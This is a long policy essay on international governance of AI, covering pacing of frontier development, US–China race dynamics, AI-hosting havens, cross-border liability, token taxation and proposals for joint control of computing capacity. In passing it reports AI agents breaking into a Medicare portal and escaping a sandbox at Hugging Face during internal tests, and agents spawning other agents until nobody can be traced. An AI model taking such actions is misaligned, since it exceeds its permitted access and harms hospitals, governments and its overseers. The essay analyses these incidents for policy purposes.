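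An Anthropic co-founder proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He also wants to keep the democracies' lead over China as large as possible, including by restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

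The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company supported the essay within days, though none named a speed. Trump refused to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion piece, reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." In the model, this corresponds to believing that W equals 1. China also responded negatively. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

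These statements suggest Preemption, but leaders may hide their fears from a rival they expect to bargain with. Trump's government did agree to set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which would make little sense if it thought the danger was imaginary.

The New Indian Express calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document", because Amodei expects China to keep racing and aims to stop it from catching up. The article argues that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that taking away its chips won't end it. The formulas support this, because as the gap widens, the laggard has to be slightly more afraid before it pauses, since pausing leaves it with almost no chance of winning. But chip controls could make the race safer. If they raised the leader's chance from 88% to 98%, a laggard that raced while the leader paused would win about 8% of the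 time instead of 38%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from about 6% to 1%.

Since October, Anthropic has been slowing down on its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also stopped using each new frontier model for research on future models during the first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

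Critics disagree about the value of Anthropic's restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was calling for a slower race while winning it. The model would predict this, since a clear leader has the least to lose from a joint pause, but the danger is no less real. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

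The more serious difficulty is that the American lead is short. Amodei hoped in September to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, but he estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone slowed down for that long, it would use up its whole lead unless chip controls lengthened it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years are necessary, so an international agreement is probably required. He would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

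### Different remedies

An agreement to slow the race could start with just the United States and China, which dominate the database of AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues compiled. If the two governments are in the Trust world, each mainly needs to know that the other has stopped, which is hard to check. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From the outside, a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. A pause would therefore require inspections that both governments trusted.

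Such an agreement would do little about havens. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a similar difficulty with companies that make DNA to order. Screening their orders could stop someone from obtaining the genetic material of a dangerous virus, and about 34% of these companies are in China. The article recommends that the United States and China both require screening, but warns that a single lax supplier could defeat the system for everyone. Screening is therefore a weakest-link problem, and the lax supplier could be in a third country.

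Rules for havens therefore have to cover many small countries, most of which have little to fear from the frauds and break-ins that the agents they host commit abroad. Better information about the danger might persuade a superpower to pause, but it wouldn't persuade a haven to give up its hosting fees.

A common minimum standard designed for either hosting or the race could also fail to address the other. A limit on training the most powerful models would barely affect Argentina, which doesn't train any, and would still let an automated company in Buenos Aires operate without insurance. A rule requiring every agent to have insurance and keep logs would help the Portuguese hospital, but the United States and China could obey it and keep racing. Combining the two in one treaty might delay the hosting rules, which are easier to agree on, because small countries would have to wait for the United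 States and China to trust each other.

The two problems do overlap in one way. If the United States and China paused, a company that wanted to continue would look for another country with enough chips and electricity. An agreement on the race would therefore soon need to include countries that are building large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates. It could leave out the Marshall Islands, which have no such data centres but could still register thousands of companies that run AI agents.

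## What one country can do alone: liability, market access and taxation

A country that fears harm from an AI haven can act without a treaty. It can let its citizens sue the company responsible, set conditions for selling in its market, refuse to recognise companies run by AI, or tax AI where people use it. If such measures worked well enough, havens would gain little from light rules and governments would not need to coordinate. In the host's test, V + D > sH, a measure helps if it raises s, the share of the harm that the host bears, or reduces V and D, the host's gains.

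In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe the contest between governments and technology companies as a game with three steps. A government starts by regulating what happens on its own territory, where it has police, inspectors and courts. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to what companies do abroad. The United States extended its law with the CLOUD Act in 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI. The act requires American companies to hand over data in response to a warrant, wherever they keep it.

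Whether a company can escape a country's rules by moving abroad depends largely on what the government can seize. A carmaker gains little by moving its factory, because customs officers can stop the cars at the border. Digital services are much harder to stop. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and Europeans could still use the service. A company that evades rules can also share its gains with its new host country, which then has a reason to keep its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which offered technology companies incentives that Luxembourg and the Netherlands later matched.

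### Suing the foreign operator

Suppose the Portuguese hospital whose records an agent damaged wins a lawsuit against the agent's operator, a company in Buenos Aires. If the company's owners are Argentine, the payment moves part of the harm back to Argentina and raises its home share. In the ten-country example, victims abroad would have to recover about a third of their losses to raise that share from 10% to above 39%, the level above which no country gains by dropping the floor. If the owners live elsewhere, Argentina loses only the tax it would have collected on the profits paid out as compensation. At a tax rate of 25%, even full compensation would raise the home share from 10% to only 32.5%.

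But lawsuits can work even if the host country doesn't change its policy, because the company also has to consider the damages it might pay. The safeguards in the example cost 1 and prevent harm of 18. A company that expected to pay for only 6% of that harm would save money by adopting them, even if Argentine law didn't require it. This is the best reason to think that ordinary courts could achieve much of what a treaty would.

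OpenAI is a good example of a company that victims can reach. It has money, a well-known name and Australian customers, and it was already paying for part of the clean-up after the Medicare break-in. Victims can also sue an American company in the United States. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a California statute now stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

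Criminal law is less ready for such cases. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked him in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The law firm HSF Kramer's commentary on the Hugging Face attack, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), says it is unclear how computer misuse offences apply to an agent and who is responsible for its actions.

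The offence that Australia's reviewers suggested would largely avoid this problem. According to Information Age, a company would be guilty if it developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Britain already has similar offences for fraud and bribery, some of which cover conduct abroad. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that Britain will take the same approach to AI agents.

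Foreign victims face further obstacles. It may be uncertain which court can hear a case and which country's law applies, as Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of liability for AI harm across borders. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead. Cases involving several companies are harder still. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives false advice, the firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

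A victim who wins in court may still get nothing. A Portuguese court can order the seizure of a bank account in Lisbon, but Argentine courts decide whether its judgment has any effect in Buenos Aires. The company's debts may also far exceed its assets.

In other cases nobody knows whom to sue. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an agent "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or organisation. The owner may have died or disappeared, or one agent may have started others, which started more, until nobody can connect the last one to whoever set up the first.

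### Compensation schemes from other industries

Some industries have schemes that compensate victims even if they can't prove fault or the company can't pay. Tran describes how the vaccine-sharing programme Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up such schemes during the Covid-19 pandemic. People injured by a vaccine, including those in countries with weak courts, could claim compensation without showing that the manufacturer was at fault.

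Nuclear power has a more elaborate liability system. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators liable without proof of fault and required them to buy private insurance of about $50–65 million, with a federal guarantee for damage above that. In Europe, the Paris Convention and its supplementary agreement now provide three layers of cover: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. Victims can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier made the mistake, and only in the country where the accident happened.

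Under a similar scheme, the Portuguese hospital would know whom to claim from and wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But Tran doubts that the nuclear model would transfer easily to AI. A reactor has one operator with a lot of capital, while an agent may involve a developer, a start-up and a user, and the start-up may be the least able to pay. If an agent on a Norwegian server damages records in Portugal, it is also unclear where the accident happened. Tran adds that public money for vaccine injuries supports a public good, but using it for AI injuries might let companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses.

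One country can copy only part of these schemes. Portugal could create its own fund and pay the hospital quickly, but Portuguese taxpayers would bear the cost and Argentina's home share would stay the same. To make the operator or its host pay, Portugal needs their agreement or some power over them. The nuclear conventions had the same limitation. Until the late 1980s, an accident in a Paris Convention country didn't automatically create liability for damage in a country under the separate Vienna Convention.

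### Conditions on market access

A government can require every company that sells AI to its residents to buy insurance, keep logs and appoint someone its courts can reach. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to foreign providers, and to foreign organisations that use AI in their work, if people in the EU use the system's output. Most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, and the European Commission can fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

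Conditions like these reduce D, the business that a haven diverts from other countries. A company in Buenos Aires that wants European customers has to follow European rules anyway, so moving there saves it nothing on those sales.

Companies can still avoid some of the Act's requirements. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues note that copyright law may not cover training outside the EU, which gives companies a reason to train their models elsewhere. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare both happened during internal tests. If the portal had been Portuguese, lawyers could have disputed whether the Act applied.

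Such conditions also have little force against a company with no European customers to lose. If its agent damages the Portuguese hospital's records, the agent's output reaches the hospital's computers, but it would be odd to call the hospital a user of that output.

Small countries also face the risk that a company may leave rather than comply. In an invented example, a required safeguard costs a company 20 million a year, and the company earns 2 million in Portugal and 100 million in the whole EU. It will accept the rule if the EU imposes it, but not if Portugal does so alone. Even the EU can't count on compliance. Apple and Meta have both held back some AI models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Google and Meta have withdrawn services from Australia, Canada and Spain to avoid local rules. Once a company has left, the country has no leverage over it, but the country's hospitals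 can still be attacked over the internet.

Lancieri and colleagues predict that countries will regulate AI separately, with occasional cooperation among those with similar interests. They think governments consider the technology too important to let a foreign power regulate it, so they don't expect the EU's rules to become the world's. A small country outside the EU therefore can't rely on European rules to protect it.

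### Refusing to recognise an AI-run company

A company exists only in law, and other countries usually accept the law of the place where its owners registered it. Some countries instead apply the law of the company's "real seat", the place from which people run it. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company with its headquarters in Germany as a German partnership, so its members lost limited liability. EU law generally prevents member states from doing this to each other's companies, so they usually couldn't do it to companies registered in a haven inside the EU.

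Other countries could treat Argentina's automated companies in a similar way, so that the owners would have to pay for damage out of their own property. Argentina would then gain less from hosting these companies, since limited liability is a large part of what a haven offers. The measure would work best against a rich owner who puts a risky agent in a company with almost no assets and keeps a house or a bank account in the country that suffers the harm.

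A company with no staff has no obvious real seat, and if its administrator works in Buenos Aires, the usual test would place it in Argentina. A government would therefore probably need a new rule for automated companies. It should also remove the owners' protection while still recognizing that the company exists. Otherwise the victim would lose the claim on the company's own assets, which Milei considers the main benefit of legal personality.

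Pearson discusses a related proposal by Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, to register the agents themselves. An unregistered agent would be like a ship without a flag, and any law-abiding provider could refuse to serve it. Computing power would be the most important service to refuse, because every agent needs it. Pearson concedes that the rule would mainly catch agents that were already mostly law-abiding, since others could use stolen credentials, private hardware or a provider that ignores the rule. The rule would also do little for a country with hardly any data centres, which has little computing power to withhold.

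### Taxing AI where people use it

Countries can also try to collect some of the tax revenue that hosts hope for. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies often charge by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company that sold $1 of tokens to a customer in Portugal would owe Portugal 10 cents, wherever the company was registered or had its servers. The business that runs the servers would check the number of tokens and report it to the government.

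A company couldn't avoid this tax by moving to a haven, so the proposal deals well with companies that would move mainly for tax reasons. But the haven would still collect revenue of its own. Suppose an Argentine company has sales of 100 to customers abroad and costs of 60, and pays Argentina a quarter of its profit of 40, or 10. If the company bears a token tax of 10 itself, its profit falls to 30 and Argentina still collects 7.5. If the company passes the tax on to its customers, Argentina may lose even less.

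The revenue would also go to the wrong country in some cases, because the tax depends on where the customers are, not where the victims are. If a trader in Singapore uses an agent that damages a hospital in Portugal, any tax goes to Singapore, and there might be none, since Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt businesses. The tax rate would also be the same for careless and careful agents. A government could lower the rate for agents with insurance and good logs, but it would then have to check both.

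The tax would also be hard to collect. A company can divide the same text into a different number of tokens, hide the tokens its model uses for reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable checks would currently require access to the model's inner workings. People who run a freely available model on their own machines don't buy tokens, so there is no sale to tax. Retaliation is another risk, since the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop their digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that a coalition of countries introduce the tax, rather than one country alone.

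### The duty not to let others use your territory to do harm

A harmed country can also complain to the host government, because international law limits what a state may tolerate on its territory. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

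*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies two conditions for this duty in the judgment. The state must know about the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The duty, which lawyers call due diligence, requires a proper effort but doesn't guarantee a result. Austria's government, for example, thinks a state must at least tell the injured country what is happening, but doesn't have to monitor its networks constantly.

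Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a reference page from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, lists twelve states that say it is, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada describe it as a voluntary norm. Neither list includes Argentina or the United States. In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, Coco and de Souza Dias find a patchwork of protective duties and doubt whether there is a specific rule for cyberspace.

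Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that the duty covers both malfunction and misuse of AI agents, and protects people and companies abroad as well as states. Luo (2026) suggests that a government might fulfil it through businesses that rent out computing power. These businesses can identify their customers, keep records and cut off access, so a state could require them to do so where the danger is serious enough.

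The duty would probably not have helped Australia. OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare break-in until August, so the American government could hardly have known about it in June. The damage was also small, and Denmark's government, for one, believes the duty applies only to significant harm.

The knowledge condition also gives hosts a reason to stay ignorant, since a government that requires no logs or incident reports will learn less about what its AI agents do and so have less to answer for. Austria and the African Union try to prevent this by including what a state should have known. But a government may be sure that some of its automated companies will do harm and still have no reason to suspect any particular one. Costa Rica's position deals better with AI havens, because under it states also have a general duty to reduce the risk of significant harm abroad, even if the activity is lawful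 and the harm isn't physical.

Even a clear breach may have no consequences. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. In the Corfu Channel case the court ordered Albania to pay Britain compensation, but the two countries did not settle the matter until 1992. The injured state can also impose sanctions, but these do little damage if the state is small. It can appeal to the UN Security Council, which Just Security describes as often paralysed.

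### What is left over

The best policy for a country acting alone would make foreign operators liable in the country's courts, require insurance from everyone who sells in its market, remove limited liability for the owners of automated companies, and tax AI where people use it. Together these measures would probably do much to control large AI companies, which have assets and customers in many countries.

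These measures would do much less about the companies most likely to choose a haven. A company with a lot to lose abroad has to be careful wherever it registers, so it gains little by moving. Many of the companies that still want to move will have few assets, no customers in the countries they might harm, or a reason to hide. The case for coordination rests on the harm that these companies and their agents could do.

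| Why national measures fail | What the harmed country lacks | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has too few assets | Money to claim | The country of registration, by requiring insurance or capital |
| Nobody can trace the agent | Records that connect it to a person or company | The developer, the owner of the servers and the governments with power over them |
| The operator sells nothing in the harmed country | A sale to forbid or tax | The countries where the operator has its registration, servers or customers |
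| The harmed country's market is too small | A threat that the operator takes seriously | Other countries where the operator does business, if they act together |

A common floor could be worthwhile even if national measures left fairly little harm to prevent. If they prevented 90% of the harm of 18 in the ten-country example, the floor would prevent the other 1.8, at a cost of 1. If they prevented 95%, the floor would prevent only 0.9, which is less than its cost. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much harm national measures would prevent. Such measures are least likely to prevent harm from agents that nobody can trace. A country acting alone can do little against those agents except protect its own computers.

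## Which tasks must be done jointly, and which are better left to each country

National measures leave some harm uncontrolled, but that doesn't by itself justify a single treaty covering all of AI. Agreements take years of officials' time, and a country that signs one gives up some freedom to write its own rules. It makes sense to start with the minimum coordination layer, the smallest set of tasks that countries must do jointly to keep national AI policies from leaving large cross-border harms uncontrolled.

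### A test for the minimum

A task belongs in this layer only if the harm crosses borders, separate national measures leave much of it, and the gain from acting together exceeds the cost of agreeing. Once it is clear that the harm crosses borders, the rest of the test comes down to

(1 − u) × j × H > F + K.

- H is the expected harm that the task is meant to prevent, added up over all countries.
- u is the fraction of that harm that countries would prevent separately.
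- j is the fraction of the remaining harm that joint action would prevent.
- F is the cost of the safeguards themselves.
- K is the cost of agreeing on them, including the risk of agreeing on a bad rule.

In the ten-country example, if national measures already prevented 90% of the harm, the common floor would prevent another 18 in total at a cost of 10. It would be worth having only if agreeing cost less than 8.

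Even a large harm doesn't give other countries a reason to intervene unless it crosses borders. If the people harmed by a lax rule can vote to change it, they may have decided that a stricter one isn't worth its drawbacks. Foreigners may think this is a mistake, but they don't bear the consequences.

Tasks can also depend on each other. A warning that an agent has broken into a hospital's computers is more useful if it identifies the agent's operator, and identifying operators is of little use if nobody reports what their agents did. Two tasks that each fail the test might therefore pass it when considered together.

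*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, comparing nine areas of policy against four reasons for governments to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies that move to escape rules, governments that lack the capacity to regulate, and national standards that don't work together. Bengio and colleagues name the same four problems, but this is not independent support because Stephen Clare was an author of both works. All four are reasons in favour of cooperation, so a task could score well on every one even if the drawbacks of doing it jointly outweigh the benefits.

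### How many countries a task needs

Safety from foreign AI agents is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it, including those that did nothing to provide it. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), distinguishes three kinds of public good by whether the result depends on countries' total effort, the weakest effort or the single best effort. If three countries make efforts of 8, 5 and 1, the result depends on the total of 14 for the first kind, the 1 for the second and the 8 for the third.

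| What the result depends on | Result | If the most active country goes from 8 to 11 | If the least active country goes from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Single best effort | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Limiting climate change depends on countries' total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Fraud by large numbers of AI agents is similar, in that each country that makes its companies more careful removes part of the problem. An agreement can therefore do a lot of good without including every country. A review of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much to the climate. But a small country matters more if business moves there. When one of the ten countries abandons the minimum standard, the other nine still achieve 90% of the possible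 reduction in harm, but only 75% if harm grows in proportion to the business a country hosts.

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. The last naturally occurring outbreak was in Somalia in 1977, and if the authorities there had failed to contain it, the disease would have survived. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a developer in one country publishes it for anyone to download, other countries can't retrieve the copies, however careful their own rules are. An agreement would have to include every country where somebody could build or publish such a model. That is far fewer than the world's 195 countries while the most capable models require enormous data centres, but the number will rise if the models become cheaper to build.

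Universal cooperation is possible when the benefits are large enough. Barrett reports that eradicating smallpox was worth 459 times the roughly $100 million spent on it in international aid. The affected countries paid about twice that amount themselves, and counting their spending lowers the ratio to about 150. Even so, the campaign nearly failed. Barrett also expects governments to spend too little on preventing a biological attack and more on limiting the damage, since no country can rely on the others to stop one. Similarly, a government that can't prevent reckless AI development abroad will probably spend its money on protecting its own hospitals' computers.

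For a discovery, only one country's effort has to succeed. American researchers developed the polio vaccines mainly for Americans, and the whole world now uses them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives the example of formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system will behave as specified. If one country found a way to do this for advanced AI, every country could use it. In principle, countries need no agreement if one of them would gain enough to pay for the work.

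### Eight candidates

The table applies the test to eight tasks that governments might consider. "Disputed" means there is a serious argument for the opposite verdict or for a very different amount of cooperation.

| Task | Verdict | Main reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination in hiring | National | The applicant, the employer and the court are usually in the same country | No |
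| Copyright | National | Some losses cross borders, but countries disagree about what the law should protect | Yes |
| Labour rules | National | The workers can vote on the rules, and countries want different ones | No |
| Data protection | National | Countries can set conditions for companies that handle their residents' data | Yes |
| Agent identity | Joint | Victims can't trace a foreign agent without records from abroad | Yes |
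| Serious incidents | Joint | Victims may not know about the harm until someone abroad tells them | Only slightly |
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint | One careless country can endanger all the others | Yes, over how far to go |
| Safety research | Joint in part | Each country ignores the benefit to others and spends too little | Yes |

If a Portuguese company uses biased American software to choose between job applicants, Portugal can fine the company, giving it a reason to demand better software. Countries can also reach similar results by different methods. According to the Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), the EU relies on legal duties to reduce bias in AI, while Southeast Asian countries use voluntary standards and notices to users. Dennis and colleagues found lower or mixed benefits from international rules on bias.

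Labour rules are a slightly harder case, because an AI agent abroad can take a translator's job in Lisbon. But her former customers now pay less, whereas nobody gains in the same way when an agent damages a hospital's records. A country can use its own taxes and training schemes to share the customers' gain with the translator.

The case for including copyright is stronger, because companies can avoid a country's copyright law by training their models elsewhere. However, governments disagree about whether training on protected works is a harm at all, and if so how much AI companies should pay. They would have to settle this before writing joint rules, which would make agreement very difficult. For this reason, and because older treaties already guarantee authors some protection abroad, copyright is better left to each country. A novelist whose books helped to train a foreign model could reasonably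 object. The conclusion would need to change if countries began competing to attract AI companies by weakening copyright.

Data protection raises a similar disagreement. The Bennett School contrasts the African Union, which wants control over data to prevent "digital colonialism", with the Asia-Pacific trade group APEC, which promotes the free movement of data across borders. It considers both policies rational for the economies concerned. A single rule would have to overrule one of them. The argument for a common rule is that leaked personal data can do harm anywhere. But if a foreign agent steals medical records, governments can treat the theft as a serious incident without first agreeing on a general privacy law.

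Agent identity is closer to the borderline between joint and national tasks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists registering and identifying agents among the topics for international work. Meanwhile, countries are writing separate rules. Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that when countries' identity rules conflict, each company has to resolve the conflict itself. The main objection, as with registering agents in one country, is that criminals would evade the rules, so j could be small. A common system would be more useful against careless companies, which aren't trying to hide but may not keep records that a foreign victim can use.

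Warnings about serious incidents pass the test most easily. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and other countries lost time to protect themselves. The international health rules at the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report the outbreak. Australia was in a similar position to those other countries for the 83 days before OpenAI's email. OpenAI has since voluntarily warned more than 100 organisations, which suggests that a joint duty would add less for companies that already cooperate. But a government can't count on every company to do so, and passing on a warning takes little effort. Countries don't need the same laws to share warnings, and it is useful even if only two of them start.

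Joint reporting could also help countries enforce their own laws. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Robert Trager of Oxford University called for an international reporting system for AI developers and the businesses that provide computing power. He argued that it would reveal attempts to avoid domestic regulation (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, 2024).

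Cross-border harm and competition between governments are both reasons to go beyond national law on dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that checking compliance will probably require cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Countries also need test results they can compare. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the same model can appear safe or unsafe depending on the tests and on how the testers classify risks. If Japan tests a model and Brazil can't interpret the result, Brazil has to repeat the work or take the developer's word for it. The dispute is mainly about what should follow a bad result, which could be anything from a warning to a ban.

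Safety research needs less cooperation than the other joint tasks, but it probably needs some. A country will pay for a discovery alone only if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, received a quarter of the benefit, it would pay for a project alone only if the worldwide benefit was more than four times the cost. A project that cost $1 billion and was worth $3 billion to the world would bring the United States only $750 million and every other country less, so no country would pay for it alone. Governments may also hold back when paying would be worthwhile, hoping another country will pay first.

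*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint Safety Project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to companies' models. The minimum is more modest and doesn't require a common laboratory. Governments could share results and split the cost of projects that none of them would fund alone. They will not want to share everything, because safety research can also make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and give the example of research into how a model works, which can help people both supervise it and build a more powerful one.

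### What coordination costs

Bengio and colleagues warn that coordination may limit sovereignty, reduce regulatory experimentation, require slow negotiations, and make it harder for countries to adapt rules to their own culture, economy and institutions. They don't estimate how large these drawbacks are, and they consider it an open question where coordination is required.

Some joint tasks limit a country's freedom far more than others. A duty to warn Portugal about an attack on its hospitals would restrict Argentina very little, but a common labour law would restrict it a lot. Poorer countries may also suspect that rich ones are using safety rules to keep them behind. Blomquist and colleagues compare this suspicion to the climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries.

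Another danger is that all countries adopt the same bad rule. Suppose that any new AI rule has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. If ten countries each write their own, and their mistakes are unrelated, two of them will have a flawed rule on average. The other eight will show them what works better, and the chance that all ten rules are flawed is about one in 10 million. If they adopt a single rule instead, the average is still two, but there is a 20% chance that all ten countries have a flawed rule and nobody to learn from.

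A bad standard can also survive after people have noticed its faults. Barrett cites the argument that the QWERTY keyboard is an example, since few people will learn another layout while everyone else uses QWERTY. A flawed system for identifying AI agents might last just as long, and criminals could exploit any weakness they found in every participating country.

Companies may even prefer a bad rule. Lancieri and colleagues describe how companies try to capture regulation, which means turning it to their own advantage. A large AI company would find it easier to influence one international committee than 50 parliaments. It might ask for an expensive safeguard that it already has and its smaller rivals can't afford. But when 50 countries regulate separately, a company can threaten to leave each one in turn, which is harder when the countries act together.

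Governments can limit these dangers by agreeing on results and leaving the methods to each country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that coordination doesn't require identical regulation, as long as countries pay attention to the gaps between their rules. But if a shared minimum standard requires something useless, countries must still do it even if they are free to exceed the standard, so joint rules should probably expire after a few years unless governments renew them.

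### The argument for no joint layer

Some writers think governments should not attempt even a minimum of global coordination. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that national interests, domestic politics and bad timing make it nearly impossible to agree on meaningful rules before the most powerful AI arrives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes diplomacy as sensible but argues that the United States should concentrate on its own rules. If a narrow opportunity for agreement comes later, a country whose rules already work will be better placed to use it.

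The best argument against signing a treaty now is that countries will learn more by experimenting separately. AI agents are new, nobody knows which safeguards work, and a treaty would lock in today's guesses. National law also already gives the largest companies reasons to be careful. An official who spends three years negotiating a treaty could instead spend them finding weaknesses in government websites, which would protect the Medicare portal no matter who attacked it.

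In the ten-country example, if reaching agreement costs nothing, national measures are the better choice when they prevent more than about 94% of the harm that the floor would prevent. If reaching agreement costs 26, that threshold falls to 80%. A very slow negotiation could also make national measures the better choice, since a rule that takes ten years to agree on prevents no harm during those years.

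The argument is stronger against a worldwide treaty than against the four joint tasks in the table. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) agrees that uniform standards with binding global enforcement are unrealistic for now, but it recommends starting with agreements between two countries or within small groups, which can later overlap and grow. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) similarly expects networks of governments and other organisations to suit AI better than a single point of control. Leicht himself wants more work on how countries respond after powerful AI is in use, and warnings about serious incidents would help with that. Small groups are poorly suited to controlling dangerous capabilities, though, because a country that stays out may be the one that poses the danger.

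### The argument for international control of computing capacity

Some proposals go far beyond a minimum. The most ambitious would put most of the world's advanced AI chips under a single international body. The body would keep the chips in a few secure facilities, develop the most capable AI there under agreed safeguards, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Member governments would monitor the body and could halt its work, so that no person or country could use it to dominate the rest.

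The strongest reason to control computing capacity jointly is that every AI agent needs chips, wherever its operator is registered and whatever identity it uses. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing capacity and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. Whoever controlled that capacity could enforce almost any other rule about advanced AI. The United States and China would also have less reason to race, since neither could train a more powerful model in secret.

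But control of the largest data centres would do little about ordinary harm from AI havens. An automated company in Buenos Aires could commit fraud with a modest model on a few rented machines. Software is also likely to become more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that requires 27,000 chips today would require 1,000 in three years, and the body would have to control far more sites.

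Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at the history of other international regimes and found that a central organisation can be more efficient and have more political power, but can also be slow and brittle, and that strict rules may discourage countries from joining. The findings of Dennis and colleagues only partly support the proposal, because they saw strong benefits in international oversight of businesses that provide computing power but lower or mixed benefits in international rules on chip distribution.

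*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes combining national regulation with international arrangements modelled on the nuclear inspection agency and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, along with a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies. The aim is to assure governments that nobody is secretly training an unsafe model. This would go well beyond the minimum but wouldn't put most of the world's chips under single control.

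Full control by a body that held most of the world's advanced chips would be the better choice if a single failure anywhere could cause a global disaster, if building such dangerous AI still took a large and visible number of chips, and if the body was trustworthy. Suppose the minimum layer of coordination left a 1% chance of disaster each year and the body would cut this to 0.1%. If misuse of the body would be as bad as the disaster, full control would reduce the total danger only if the chance of misuse was below 0.9% a year. Nobody can yet estimate either risk with any confidence, and the body would be very hard to dissolve if its founders turned out to be wrong.

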